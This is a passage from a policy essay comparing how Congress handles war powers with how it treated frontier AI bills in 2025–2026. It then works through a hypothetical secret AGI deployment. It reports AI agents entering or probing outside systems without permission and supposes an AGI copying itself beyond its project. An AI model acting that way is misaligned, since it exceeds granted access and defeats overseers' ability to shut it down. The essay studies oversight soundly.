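Voters may punish a party for a war more than they punish its individual members. Tama thinks the Iraq war contributed to the Republicans' loss of Congress in 2006. Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war* (2026) judged in June that the war had improved the Democrats' chances in the midterms, and Republicans lost both chambers in November. When voters blame a whole party for a war, its members gain little by avoiding a vote on it, though fear may still lead them to avoid it.

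No published study seems to have tested whether members of Congress close to retirement vote differently on war. A useful one would compare the same members' votes before and after they announced they were leaving, and separate those who retired by choice from those who had lost a primary. The departing senators of 2026 would not settle the question, because they divided over the Iran war.

### How well party predicts the votes

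There also seems to be no statistical study of the 2026 roll calls on Iran. But simple arithmetic on seven votes shows how closely members have followed their parties. The last column gives the share who voted with the majority of their party, counting independents with the party they usually sided with.

| Vote | Result | Crossed party lines | Voted with their party |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, authorize Kosovo air strikes, 1999 | 213–213 | 57 | 87% |
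| House, withdraw from Kosovo, 1999 | 139–290 | 104 | 76% |
| House, authorize the Libya operation, 2011 | 123–295 | 78 | 81% |
| Senate, end involvement in Yemen, March 2019 | 54–46 | 7 | 93% |
| Senate, end hostilities against Iran, 2020 | 55–45 | 8 | 92% |
| Senate, limit force against Iran, June 2025 | 47–53 | 2 | 98% |
| Senate, end the Iran war, 4 March 2026 | 47–53 | 2 | 98% |

In all seven votes, most of the president's party voted as he wished and most of the other party voted against him. Predicting each member's vote from only their party and the president's position would have been right at least three-quarters of the time, and nearly always by 2025. Ruhl describes the June 2025 vote as nearly on party lines, and Tama cites polarization as the cause of members' growing reluctance to challenge a president of their own party. The table mixes two chambers and different kinds of measure,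 so it is only rough evidence of a trend.

Party labels also stand for real beliefs. Hulme cites recent research that found ideology shapes members' views on foreign policy more than partisan opportunism does. A Republican who votes to continue a war against Iran may be loyal to Trump, may have wanted such a war for years, or both, and we can't tell which from the roll call.

Party control nevertheless predicts how members will vote, and whether a president will start a major operation, better than evasion or abdication does. If presidents could evade the law simply by reinterpreting or ignoring it, the party holding Congress should not have affected whether they started major operations, yet Howell and Pevehouse found that it did. Legal arguments about "hostilities" predict how a president will defend a war after the deadline, but every recent president could have used them, so they cannot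 explain why some crises led to war and others did not.

The research supports Ely's account of what legislators want more than his account of the result. Members of both parties have urged presidents to act while refusing to vote, and in 2026 Republicans declined to authorize their own president's war. But if Howell and Pevehouse, Kriner and Hulme are even partly right, Congress kept a good deal of influence after it stopped voting, with more over large operations than small ones and more before the fighting began than after.

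Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 with Trump still in office, which will be a new test of Howell and Pevehouse's findings. Those findings suggest that he will be less likely to start another major operation than he was in February 2026, even though his opponents will still lack the votes to override a veto.

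## How Congress treated frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers, advocacy groups and some AI companies asked Congress to set rules for *frontier AI*, the most capable models of the day and the most likely route to AGI. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law setting safety rules for these models. Members had given speeches, held hearings and introduced many bills, but the main recorded votes were about state law and the cost of electricity.

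| Measure | What it would do | Furthest stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws | Discourage states from regulating AI for ten years | Senate removed it from a budget bill, 99–1 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Make developers take part in federal testing | Referred to a Senate committee |
| Eleven bills on research, education and related subjects | Carry out most of a larger AI package | Cleared a House committee |
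| FRONTIER Act | Require safety plans, audits and incident reports, and allow emergency orders | Referred to a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Require a "kill switch" | One senator blocked it, with no recorded vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development | Introduced |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Have state regulators consider charging data centers for new power infrastructure | Passed the House 417–3, blocked in the Senate 57–43 |
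| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Change energy permitting and protect customers from data-center costs | Senate voted 73–25 to advance it |

### The vote on state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Donald Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the Senate's version, states that regulated AI would only have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove even that (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the amendment, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it. Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, three days later (Inside Privacy, *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*).

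All 100 senators took a position on a provision with real legal effect, but the decision they made was to leave lawmaking to state legislators. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". She probably meant it, and the position was also politically safe, because no senator would have to answer for what a state did next. The tally may also overstate opposition to the provision. Senators had negotiated over it for weeks, and once it was sure to lose, its remaining supporters had little to gain by voting with Tillis.

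Trump then tried to get part of the same result by executive order. In December 2025 he told the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Five months earlier, the Senate had refused to attach a similar condition to a fund of about $500 million. Trump's order looks like the evasion in the war cases, although the effort had stalled by June 2026.

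In June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that proposed a trade instead. For three years, it would *preempt* (override) state laws on how companies build AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and pay for independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

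The trade did not last. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the safety part of the package so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

On 29 September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers any AI system whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program that tests whether such systems could deceive people, escape human control or be used as weapons by foreign adversaries. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model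 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. A company that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

The bill is milder than the fines suggest. Developers would have to take part in the tests, but they would not have to pass, so a company could cooperate fully, get an alarming report and release the system anyway. The ban also covers only "deployment", which the bill defines as giving access to somebody outside the company. It would not stop a company from training a dangerous system or using it internally.

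Hawley and Blumenthal left the harder decisions to Congress. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend permanent rules. The program would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence (AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks and might escape their control), including "potential nationalization". The secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This is lawful after *Chadha* because Congress would be approving the change by law instead of vetoing it. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

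The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed the referral as the latest action. In September 2026 the two sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their warning that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The committee does not appear to have acted since, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

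### After the incidents of summer 2026

The warning followed a series of incidents with AI *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes further disclosures by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that their models had entered or probed outside systems without permission. The systems OpenAI's models entered or probed included American and Australian government websites.

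Many of these incidents happened during testing, before the companies released the models. The Hawley–Blumenthal ban on deployment would therefore not have prevented them, though federal testers might have learned sooner what the agents could do.

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September in the Senate subcommittee he chairs. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, told senators that agents now take too many actions, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Painter asked for more public reporting of incidents, and several senators agreed. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do.

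By then Hawley had also outlined a bill, described in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that would make developers liable for agents they had designed recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Courts would apply the rule after harm occurred, so members of Congress would not have to judge in advance which systems were too dangerous to build. Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence.

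Senators tried to pass two AI safety bills on the floor that month. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by *unanimous consent*, which passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. The bill would have required developers of advanced systems to build in a kill switch, but let them decide when to use it. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared such a broad rule would cover search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

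Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, suffered a similar defeat when a Republican objected to his AI safety bill (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate passed two of his other bills, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the IRS.

These requests for unanimous consent put only a few senators on record. Kennedy and Warner could show that they had tried, while colleagues who welcomed the objections did not have to say so. Such requests are likely to fail when a bill is disputed, so they are weak evidence that either man expected to pass a law and even weaker evidence about the rest of the Senate.

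### Votes on electricity bills

Congress did hold recorded votes on the data centers that run AI models. Voters feared higher electricity prices, and the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3. The bill required state regulators to consider, but not to adopt, standards that would make companies pay for the new energy infrastructure their data centers need. Senate Republicans brought it up a few weeks before the midterms, but the vote to advance it was 57 to 43, short of the 60 votes it needed.

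According to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, all but four Senate Democrats opposed the bill. Chuck Schumer, their leader, said they wanted a mandatory rule because an optional one "means zero". The abdication explanation predicts that members will prefer a measure without much effect, but most Senate Democrats rejected this one even though it was popular and an election was near. Their motives were partly electoral, however, because passage would have helped the bill's chief Senate sponsor, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close race.

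On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broader energy bill that includes protections for electricity customers. So senators of both parties were willing to vote on AI when the issue was household electricity costs.

### Who kept the safety bills from a vote

Members did have binding measures available. The most developed was the FRONTIER Act, the safety part of the package Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, says the act would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That power is much stronger than anything in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and it would also cover a model still in testing.

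No member had to vote on it, because AI bills have no fast track like the one Democrats used to force votes on Iran. Committee chairs and party leaders control which bills the chambers consider. In September Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week election recess, and told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Eleven bills carrying most of the rest of the package had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

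The main Senate negotiation was between Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. One idea senators were debating was a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could not take up a bill before the election. By November he was talking about common ground in the next Congress.

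House Republicans still hoped in late November to pass their summer bill before the Democratic majority arrived on 3 January, according to Vedomosti (2026), a Russian newspaper. The bill would give the Commerce Department's AI standards center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

Republican leaders kept the main bills from a vote, and individual Republicans blocked two smaller ones. This fits the structural explanation, since their president opposed regulation and a vote might have divided the party or sent him a bill he did not want. It also fits blame avoidance, because the leaders spared their members a choice between anxious voters and the president. Roll-call votes on war help somewhat to distinguish these motives, but there are no such votes on AI safety.

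Several bills would also give the emergency decision to the executive. The FRONTIER Act would assign it to the commerce secretary, and a kill-switch bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. The president can fire both officials. These bills fall somewhere between what Louis Fisher called delegation and abdication, because Congress would define the danger in law but leave the president's appointees to judge whether it existed.

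In September, Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which takes the opposite approach. Congress itself would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

### What Trump did without Congress

In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. That month his administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

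The executive took two frontier models off the market without a new law, which is the closest parallel to a president starting a war on his own authority. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Their objections may have helped to end the controls, although a company was also suing. Neither chamber appears to have voted to confirm or limit the power, so another administration could try the same thing.

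On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Blumenthal replied at Hawley's hearing that companies could simply stop being "morally bound". *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), a Czech report on a later meeting between the companies and the government, says the companies agreed to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year. The committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027.

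In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February. The force also asked companies to disclose incidents immediately, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), but did not require them to.

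Congress does not seem to have voted to authorize, fund or limit either the accord or the force. The accord was a voluntary promise and needed no statute. Clayton and his three vice chairs already held government posts, so Trump could begin without asking Congress for money, as he had in the Iran war.

The year-end bills gave members another opportunity to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. By mid-October the annual defense policy bill had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), and members then tried to add chip limits. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. A scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a suspected Chinese agent had increased the pressure for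 limits. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. Both Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

If the ban passes, Congress will have limited the president on a central part of AI policy, against his administration's practice and through a bill he needs. The abdication explanation does not predict that. But the ban would restrict what China can buy without regulating what American companies build, and members of both parties can support it without appearing to slow American AI. The separate fight over government funding is mainly about Iran, and the demands do not appear to have included any limit on AI development or on the Super Intelligence Force.

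### Reasons other than blame avoidance

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, found senators divided in September over how far their bill should go. Some members of Congress want federal testing, others want liability, and Sanders wants a ban. Members also disagree about whether federal rules should replace state ones, the issue on which Obernolte and Trahan began to disagree.

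The companies disagreed with safety advocates as well. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Critics thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and the company said it would reconsider some terms. Such disagreement can delay a bill even if every member is willing to vote, so it is the best alternative explanation to blame avoidance. But it does not explain why leaders avoided test votes on narrower measures such as disclosure rules and outside audits. According to Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, both large developers and safety advocates supported those measures.

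Committee rivalry slowed the work. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so Obernolte and Trahan divided it. After the election John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance Committee chairman, wanted to see the details first. Some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a similar panel there. These fights do not fit John Hart Ely's theory well, because members who want to keep a subject in their own committee are asking for responsibility, or at least for the attention and influence that come with it.

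The influence of money is harder to judge, because without recorded votes nobody can tell whether members who received industry donations voted differently from others. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favored light regulation. Such donations may have made members cautious. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that by May 2026 large technology firms were increasingly lobbying for a single national standard in place of state laws. By that autumn, though, the industry was divided, with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI calling for a slower pace.

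Trump was openly opposed, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" on 14 September, and he could veto any bill that reached him. But Congress passed resolutions on Yemen and Iran in 2019 and 2020 expecting him to veto them, so a threatened veto does not by itself prevent a vote. AI bills also failed under Joe Biden, who wanted them. His administration asked Congress to act in 2023, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and others, and in 2024 his working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years.

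Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that this secrecy helped defeat several bipartisan bills because neither the press nor the public could follow the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Republicans controlled the House by then, so the bills' failure is not a clean test of what a willing Congress would do, but it does show that Trump's opposition cannot be the whole explanation.

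Public opinion favored action. In a September poll cited in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A member worried about blame could have gained from voting for safety rules, though that vote could look foolish later if China took the lead or the stock market fell. The many bills and statements are what one would expect either from members who wanted to be seen to care or from members who did care and could not get a vote.

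### The states that did legislate

California, New York and Illinois passed frontier safety laws while Congress did not act. Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act would replace these laws with federal rules. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025. In September 2026 it added frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) describes these two laws among many others on AI.

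In each of the three states, one party controls the legislature and the governor's office and broadly favors regulation, an advantage that supporters of regulation lacked in Washington. That supports the structural explanation. State legislators also face less risk, because voters do not hold them responsible for national defense or competition with China, and a law about disclosure and audits does not oblige them to decide whether to shut down a particular system.

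Even so, these votes carried some risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California's legislators voted to regulate an industry that employs their constituents and pays taxes to their state.

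## How legislators might treat an urgent AGI decision

Congress has not yet voted on whether a particular AI system may run. Comparing a hypothetical case with the war votes can at least show where the three explanations would differ.

Suppose that a government project has built an AGI system, and on 1 March the president secretly tells eight congressional leaders that it will start work on 22 March. An emergency law lets him deploy it for sixty days, after which his authority lapses unless Congress approves. No such law exists, and the government does not appear to have such a project, although the bipartisan U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed creating one modeled on the Manhattan Project in November 2024, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The predictions for this case are inferences from how Congress has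 handled war.

### Notice to eight leaders

American law already lets a president limit reports of the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders of the two chambers and their intelligence committees. Those leaders can't discuss what they hear with most colleagues or staff, and if it concerned AGI, they would also struggle to judge it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, calls national-security AI a "double black box" because classification hides the decision from outsiders and even the officials who make it cannot fully see how the system reached its recommendation (*The Double Black Box*, Just Security). She adds that thin staffing and limited expertise already hamper Congress's oversight.

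The evasion explanation predicts that the president will tell as few people as possible, as late as possible, and that leaders of both parties will object. The abdication explanation predicts that the leaders will accept the secrecy, partly because it lets the other 527 members say later that they knew nothing. The structural explanation predicts that only the opposition's leaders will press for more members to be briefed.

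Researchers could look for a written request, made before 22 March, that the president brief the full intelligence and armed services committees. If leaders of both parties sign one and he refuses, that supports the evasion explanation, while abdication looks more likely if nobody writes one. There is a small precedent. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that senior members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on military AI, covering topics such as document retention, vendor contracts and cybersecurity safeguards. Both were ranking members, the most senior members from the minority party, which fits the structural explanation. However, a request about a secret AGI project might stay classified for years, so neither voters nor researchers could learn from it in time.

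### Four possible starting dates

If the emergency law says "deployment" without defining it, the sixty days could start on any of several dates.

| Event | Date | Sixty days end |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders receive notice | 1 March | 30 April |
| Project staff use the system to write code for its successor | 10 March | 9 May |
| Military and intelligence agencies get access | 22 March | 21 May |
| Engineers connect the system to the internet | 5 April | 4 June |

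The president gains up to five weeks by choosing the last date. His lawyers could also call each upgrade a new system with its own sixty days, much as Trump treated a ceasefire as the end of one conflict in his letter of May 2026. If only access by outsiders counted under the law, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a government project could use its system internally for years without starting the sixty days.

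Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, points out that notice rules for war and covert action assume separate, identifiable acts, but a military AI system may run continuously in the background. Congress would have to decide in advance which decisions or incidents it wanted to hear about. Unlike an air strike, a system that gains a few more permissions every week may have no obvious start date.

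All three explanations predict that the president will favor a late date, but they differ on how Congress will respond. Either chamber could adopt a resolution by simple majority stating that the period began on 10 March. It would not bind him, but members could no longer say that the date was unclear. A bipartisan majority for it would suggest that Congress wants the deadline to work, which is the premise of the evasion explanation. A party-line vote would support the structural explanation. If the opposition controls a chamber and its leaders never schedule a vote on the resolution, abdication is the better explanation.

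### The first vote

If the whole Congress learned of the project in late March, its first recorded vote would probably be about procedure. A leader might move to postpone a decision until the project had reported its early results. That would sound responsible, but it could use up weeks of the sixty days. Senators set aside measures on the Gulf tankers, Panama and Kosovo in much the same way.

If presidential evasion is the main reason the War Powers Resolution failed, members of Congress would be expected to reject a delay in the AGI decision and demand documents, which the president would then withhold. If the main reason is congressional abdication, a comfortable bipartisan majority would be expected to vote for the delay. A structural explanation predicts a party-line split, but that result would leave some doubt about the cause, because members of the president's party might be protecting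 him or themselves.

An immediate vote to *approve* the system would help show whether those members are acting from loyalty or fear of blame. Loyal supporters would probably vote for approval, since the president needs it, while members who fear blame would probably avoid this vote too. In the Iran war, Republicans had a partisan reason not to authorize the fighting, because Trump denied that he needed permission. A president who invokes a law that requires approval can no longer make that argument.

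Members might also change sides after a private briefing, as one senator did when the Senate reversed itself on Iran in June 2026. With AGI, they would be even less able to check what officials told them.

### The deadline and the funding bill

On paper, the emergency law favors the project's opponents, because a majority in either chamber can end the president's authority by refusing to renew it. The structural explanation therefore predicts that a chamber controlled by the opposition will let the authority lapse, and that the president's party will openly renew it where it has the votes.

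The outcome is less clear under the abdication explanation. Congressional leaders might put a short extension into a large bill that everybody wants, so that nobody votes on the system itself. Or they might let the deadline pass and accept the president's claim that a new period has begun. Under the evasion explanation, the president keeps the system running, probably by claiming power over it as commander in chief, while a majority in Congress protests and goes to court.

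A system still running the day after the deadline would be consistent with all three explanations. Congress's actions over the next few weeks would be more informative, because a majority that meant to stop the project could formally declare that the authority had ended and refuse to pass any bill that funded the project.

The project could pay for computing and electricity from existing accounts until the fiscal year ended on 30 September, more than four months after a deadline of 21 May. Congress could put new money in the classified part of a defense bill, where most members would approve a total without learning the project's share.

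A separate recorded vote on that share would be the best test in the sequence. If a chamber refused to approve the system in May but voted separately to fund it in September, fear of responsibility would be hard to rule out. If the chamber also refused the money and the president funded the system from other accounts, he would be evading a limit that members had tried to enforce.

### How far the comparison with war holds

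Secrecy would make it easier for members of Congress to avoid a decision about AGI than it was to avoid one about Iran. A large war becomes public within hours, but a secret AGI deployment might never become public, and voters cannot hold accountable members who make no visible choice.

Legislators would also depend on the executive for technical facts. During a war, members can hear from soldiers, reporters and allied governments, but an AGI project's staff might hold the only test results. AI companies can be another source. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions in April 2026, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). But a company working on the government's project would have a reason not to contradict its customer. Patel doubts that AI companies will act as a check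 on national security agencies, given how hard the companies have pushed for the agencies to use AI.

Fear of China would also discourage a no vote. Patel relays Deeks's warning that Congress may have little interest in oversight when both parties think AI is the key to winning a new cold war. A member who helps to delay the system can expect blame if China deploys one first. This fear could lead Congress to vote yes quickly just as easily as it could lead Congress to stay silent. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned at a House roundtable in April 2026 that the country could lose its edge if Congress failed to act on security concerns.

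The roundtable also showed some pressures that could make members less likely to avoid a decision. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Dave Min, a California Democrat, said people in members' districts would soon feel the effects of AI, and that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare. Worries about jobs could make silence politically risky, but they also give members a reason to avoid the issue. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what districts should do to attract AI firms. Sixty days is also probably too short for voters to connect lost jobs with one secret system.

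Members of Congress who vote against funding an AGI project are hard to accuse of abandoning soldiers under fire, an accusation that has protected war spending for decades. That could change if the armed forces come to rely on the system. If an AGI system were already guarding military networks, a vote to switch it off could look like a vote to put troops at risk. At the roundtable, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised concerns about the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran.

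While an AGI project stayed secret, legislators would probably be more inclined to avoid a decision about it than they are to avoid decisions about war. Once the project became public, they might well be less inclined to, because most Americans were already uneasy about the pace of AI.

### When Congress acted within days

A rival prediction is that Congress will act quickly instead of stalling. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), the law professors Posner and Vermeule argued that legislators in an emergency promptly hand broad power to the executive. In their account, legislators have little motive to prepare for a crisis, and once it begins they are too numerous and know too little to manage it. Congress normally defeats proposals by doing nothing, but in a crisis a frightened public demands action, and leaders do not want to look like obstructionists. Posner and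 Vermeule took the outline of the argument from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who thought that legislatures "come too late" to crises.

They tested it on the September 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. The 2008 vote tallies also appear in Ballotpedia's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*.

| Date | Chamber | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2001 | Senate | Authorize force against those responsible for the attacks | Passed 98–0 |
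| 14 September 2001 | House | The same resolution | Passed 420–1 |
| 29 September 2008 | House | Bank rescue, first version | Failed 205–228 |
| 1 October 2008 | Senate | Bank rescue, revised | Passed 74–25 |
| 3 October 2008 | House | Bank rescue, revised | Passed 263–171 |

The White House gave congressional leaders a draft authorization on 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) recounts that the leaders negotiated the text themselves and bypassed the committees. They removed a clause that would have let George W. Bush use force "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", whoever was behind them. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, later wrote that he refused a request from the administration, made minutes before the vote, to add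 authority to use force inside the United States.

The remaining text was still very broad. It allowed Bush to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against any nation, organization or person that he determined had carried out or aided the attacks, or had harbored those responsible. The resolution named no country and set no end date. The House rejected a motion by John Tierney, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have required a report every sixty days. Bush signed the resolution on 18 September.

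On 19 September 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a bill that would let him spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets without court review. Ten days later the House rejected an expanded version, and the Dow Jones index fell by 778 points. The Senate added tax breaks and other inducements, and the House then passed the bill with 58 new yes votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession is just beginning*.

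Congress added oversight and some judicial review, but it also gave the Treasury more power than Paulson had requested, including power to buy shares in banks. The Treasury soon dropped the plan to buy mortgage assets and bought bank shares instead. When Congress failed to pass a separate rescue for carmakers that winter, the administration used the bank rescue money for them, on the theory that a carmaker is a "financial institution" if it lends to its customers. Posner and Vermeule think the law's loose definition allowed this. An emergency AGI law with an equally loose definition could also be used for purposes that Congress had declined to approve.

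These votes count against the abdication explanation but don't refute it. Nearly every member went on record within two weeks of the request, and in 2001 within two days. But Paul Ryan, a Wisconsin Republican who voted for the first rescue bill, said his colleagues' first choice was for it to pass while they voted against it. Too many of them voted against it, and it failed. A near-unanimous vote can also help members avoid blame, because a member who votes with 419 others does not stand out.

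The votes don't fit the structural explanation well. In September 2008, about 60 percent of House Democrats supported a Republican president's first financial rescue bill, while only a third of House Republicans did. Posner and Vermeule conclude that party control matters less in emergencies.

Their theory depends on an event that the public can see. The country had been attacked in 2001 and well-known banks were failing in 2008, but in the hypothetical AGI case only eight leaders have heard anything. The rival prediction therefore becomes much stronger if something happens in public, such as a large AI-driven cyberattack or the announcement of a Chinese AGI system. Until then, avoidance seems more likely. This too is an inference from only two crises.

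Philip Wallach's study of the 2008 financial crisis gives a milder account of what such grants lead to. The New Rambler's *Review of TO THE EDGE* quotes him agreeing that officials "cobbled together authorities where they could find them", but he observes that this hardly produced an unchecked leader. Some members of Congress want to act before the next emergency. *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (Alder, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group wrote to House leaders in September 2026 urging a response to AI "warning shots before true catastrophes occur".

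### Why a late vote may be worthless

A vote to end a war on its sixtieth day can still prevent the harm that further fighting would cause. A vote to shut down an AGI after deployment may come too late to prevent any harm, because someone might already have stolen the model's weights, the system might have copied itself to computers outside the project, or a rival government might have deployed its own AGI in response. Switching off the original would not reverse any of these.

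A simple calculation shows how quickly a vote could lose its value. If each week carries the same chance *r* that the deployment becomes irreversible, the chance that a vote after *w* weeks can still undo it is

$$(1-r)^w$$

If a deployment has a 10 percent chance each week of becoming irreversible, a vote after sixty days (about 8.6 weeks) would still matter in about 41 percent of cases. At 25 percent a week, it would matter in about 8 percent. If the deployment is irreversible from the first day, the vote would never matter. Nobody knows the real rates, which would depend heavily on how the project confined the system.

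Even a unanimous Congress cannot recall a copy of an AGI system after its release. This is true whether Congress failed to stop the release because the president disputed the deadline's starting date, party leaders scheduled no vote, or a third of the Senate sustained a veto. Congress therefore has to approve a deployment of this kind before it begins.

Many deployments would be reversible, at least for a while. Staff could shut down a system that ran only in the project's own data centers, so a sixty-day limit might work tolerably well for it. Waiting for prior approval could also be dangerous, because the country might need the system urgently to stop an attack. But officials would be the ones claiming urgency, and members of Congress would have few ways to check the claim.

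### Published proposals for oversight

There seems to be no empirical study of how legislators would treat a national AGI project. The published work mostly proposes institutions.

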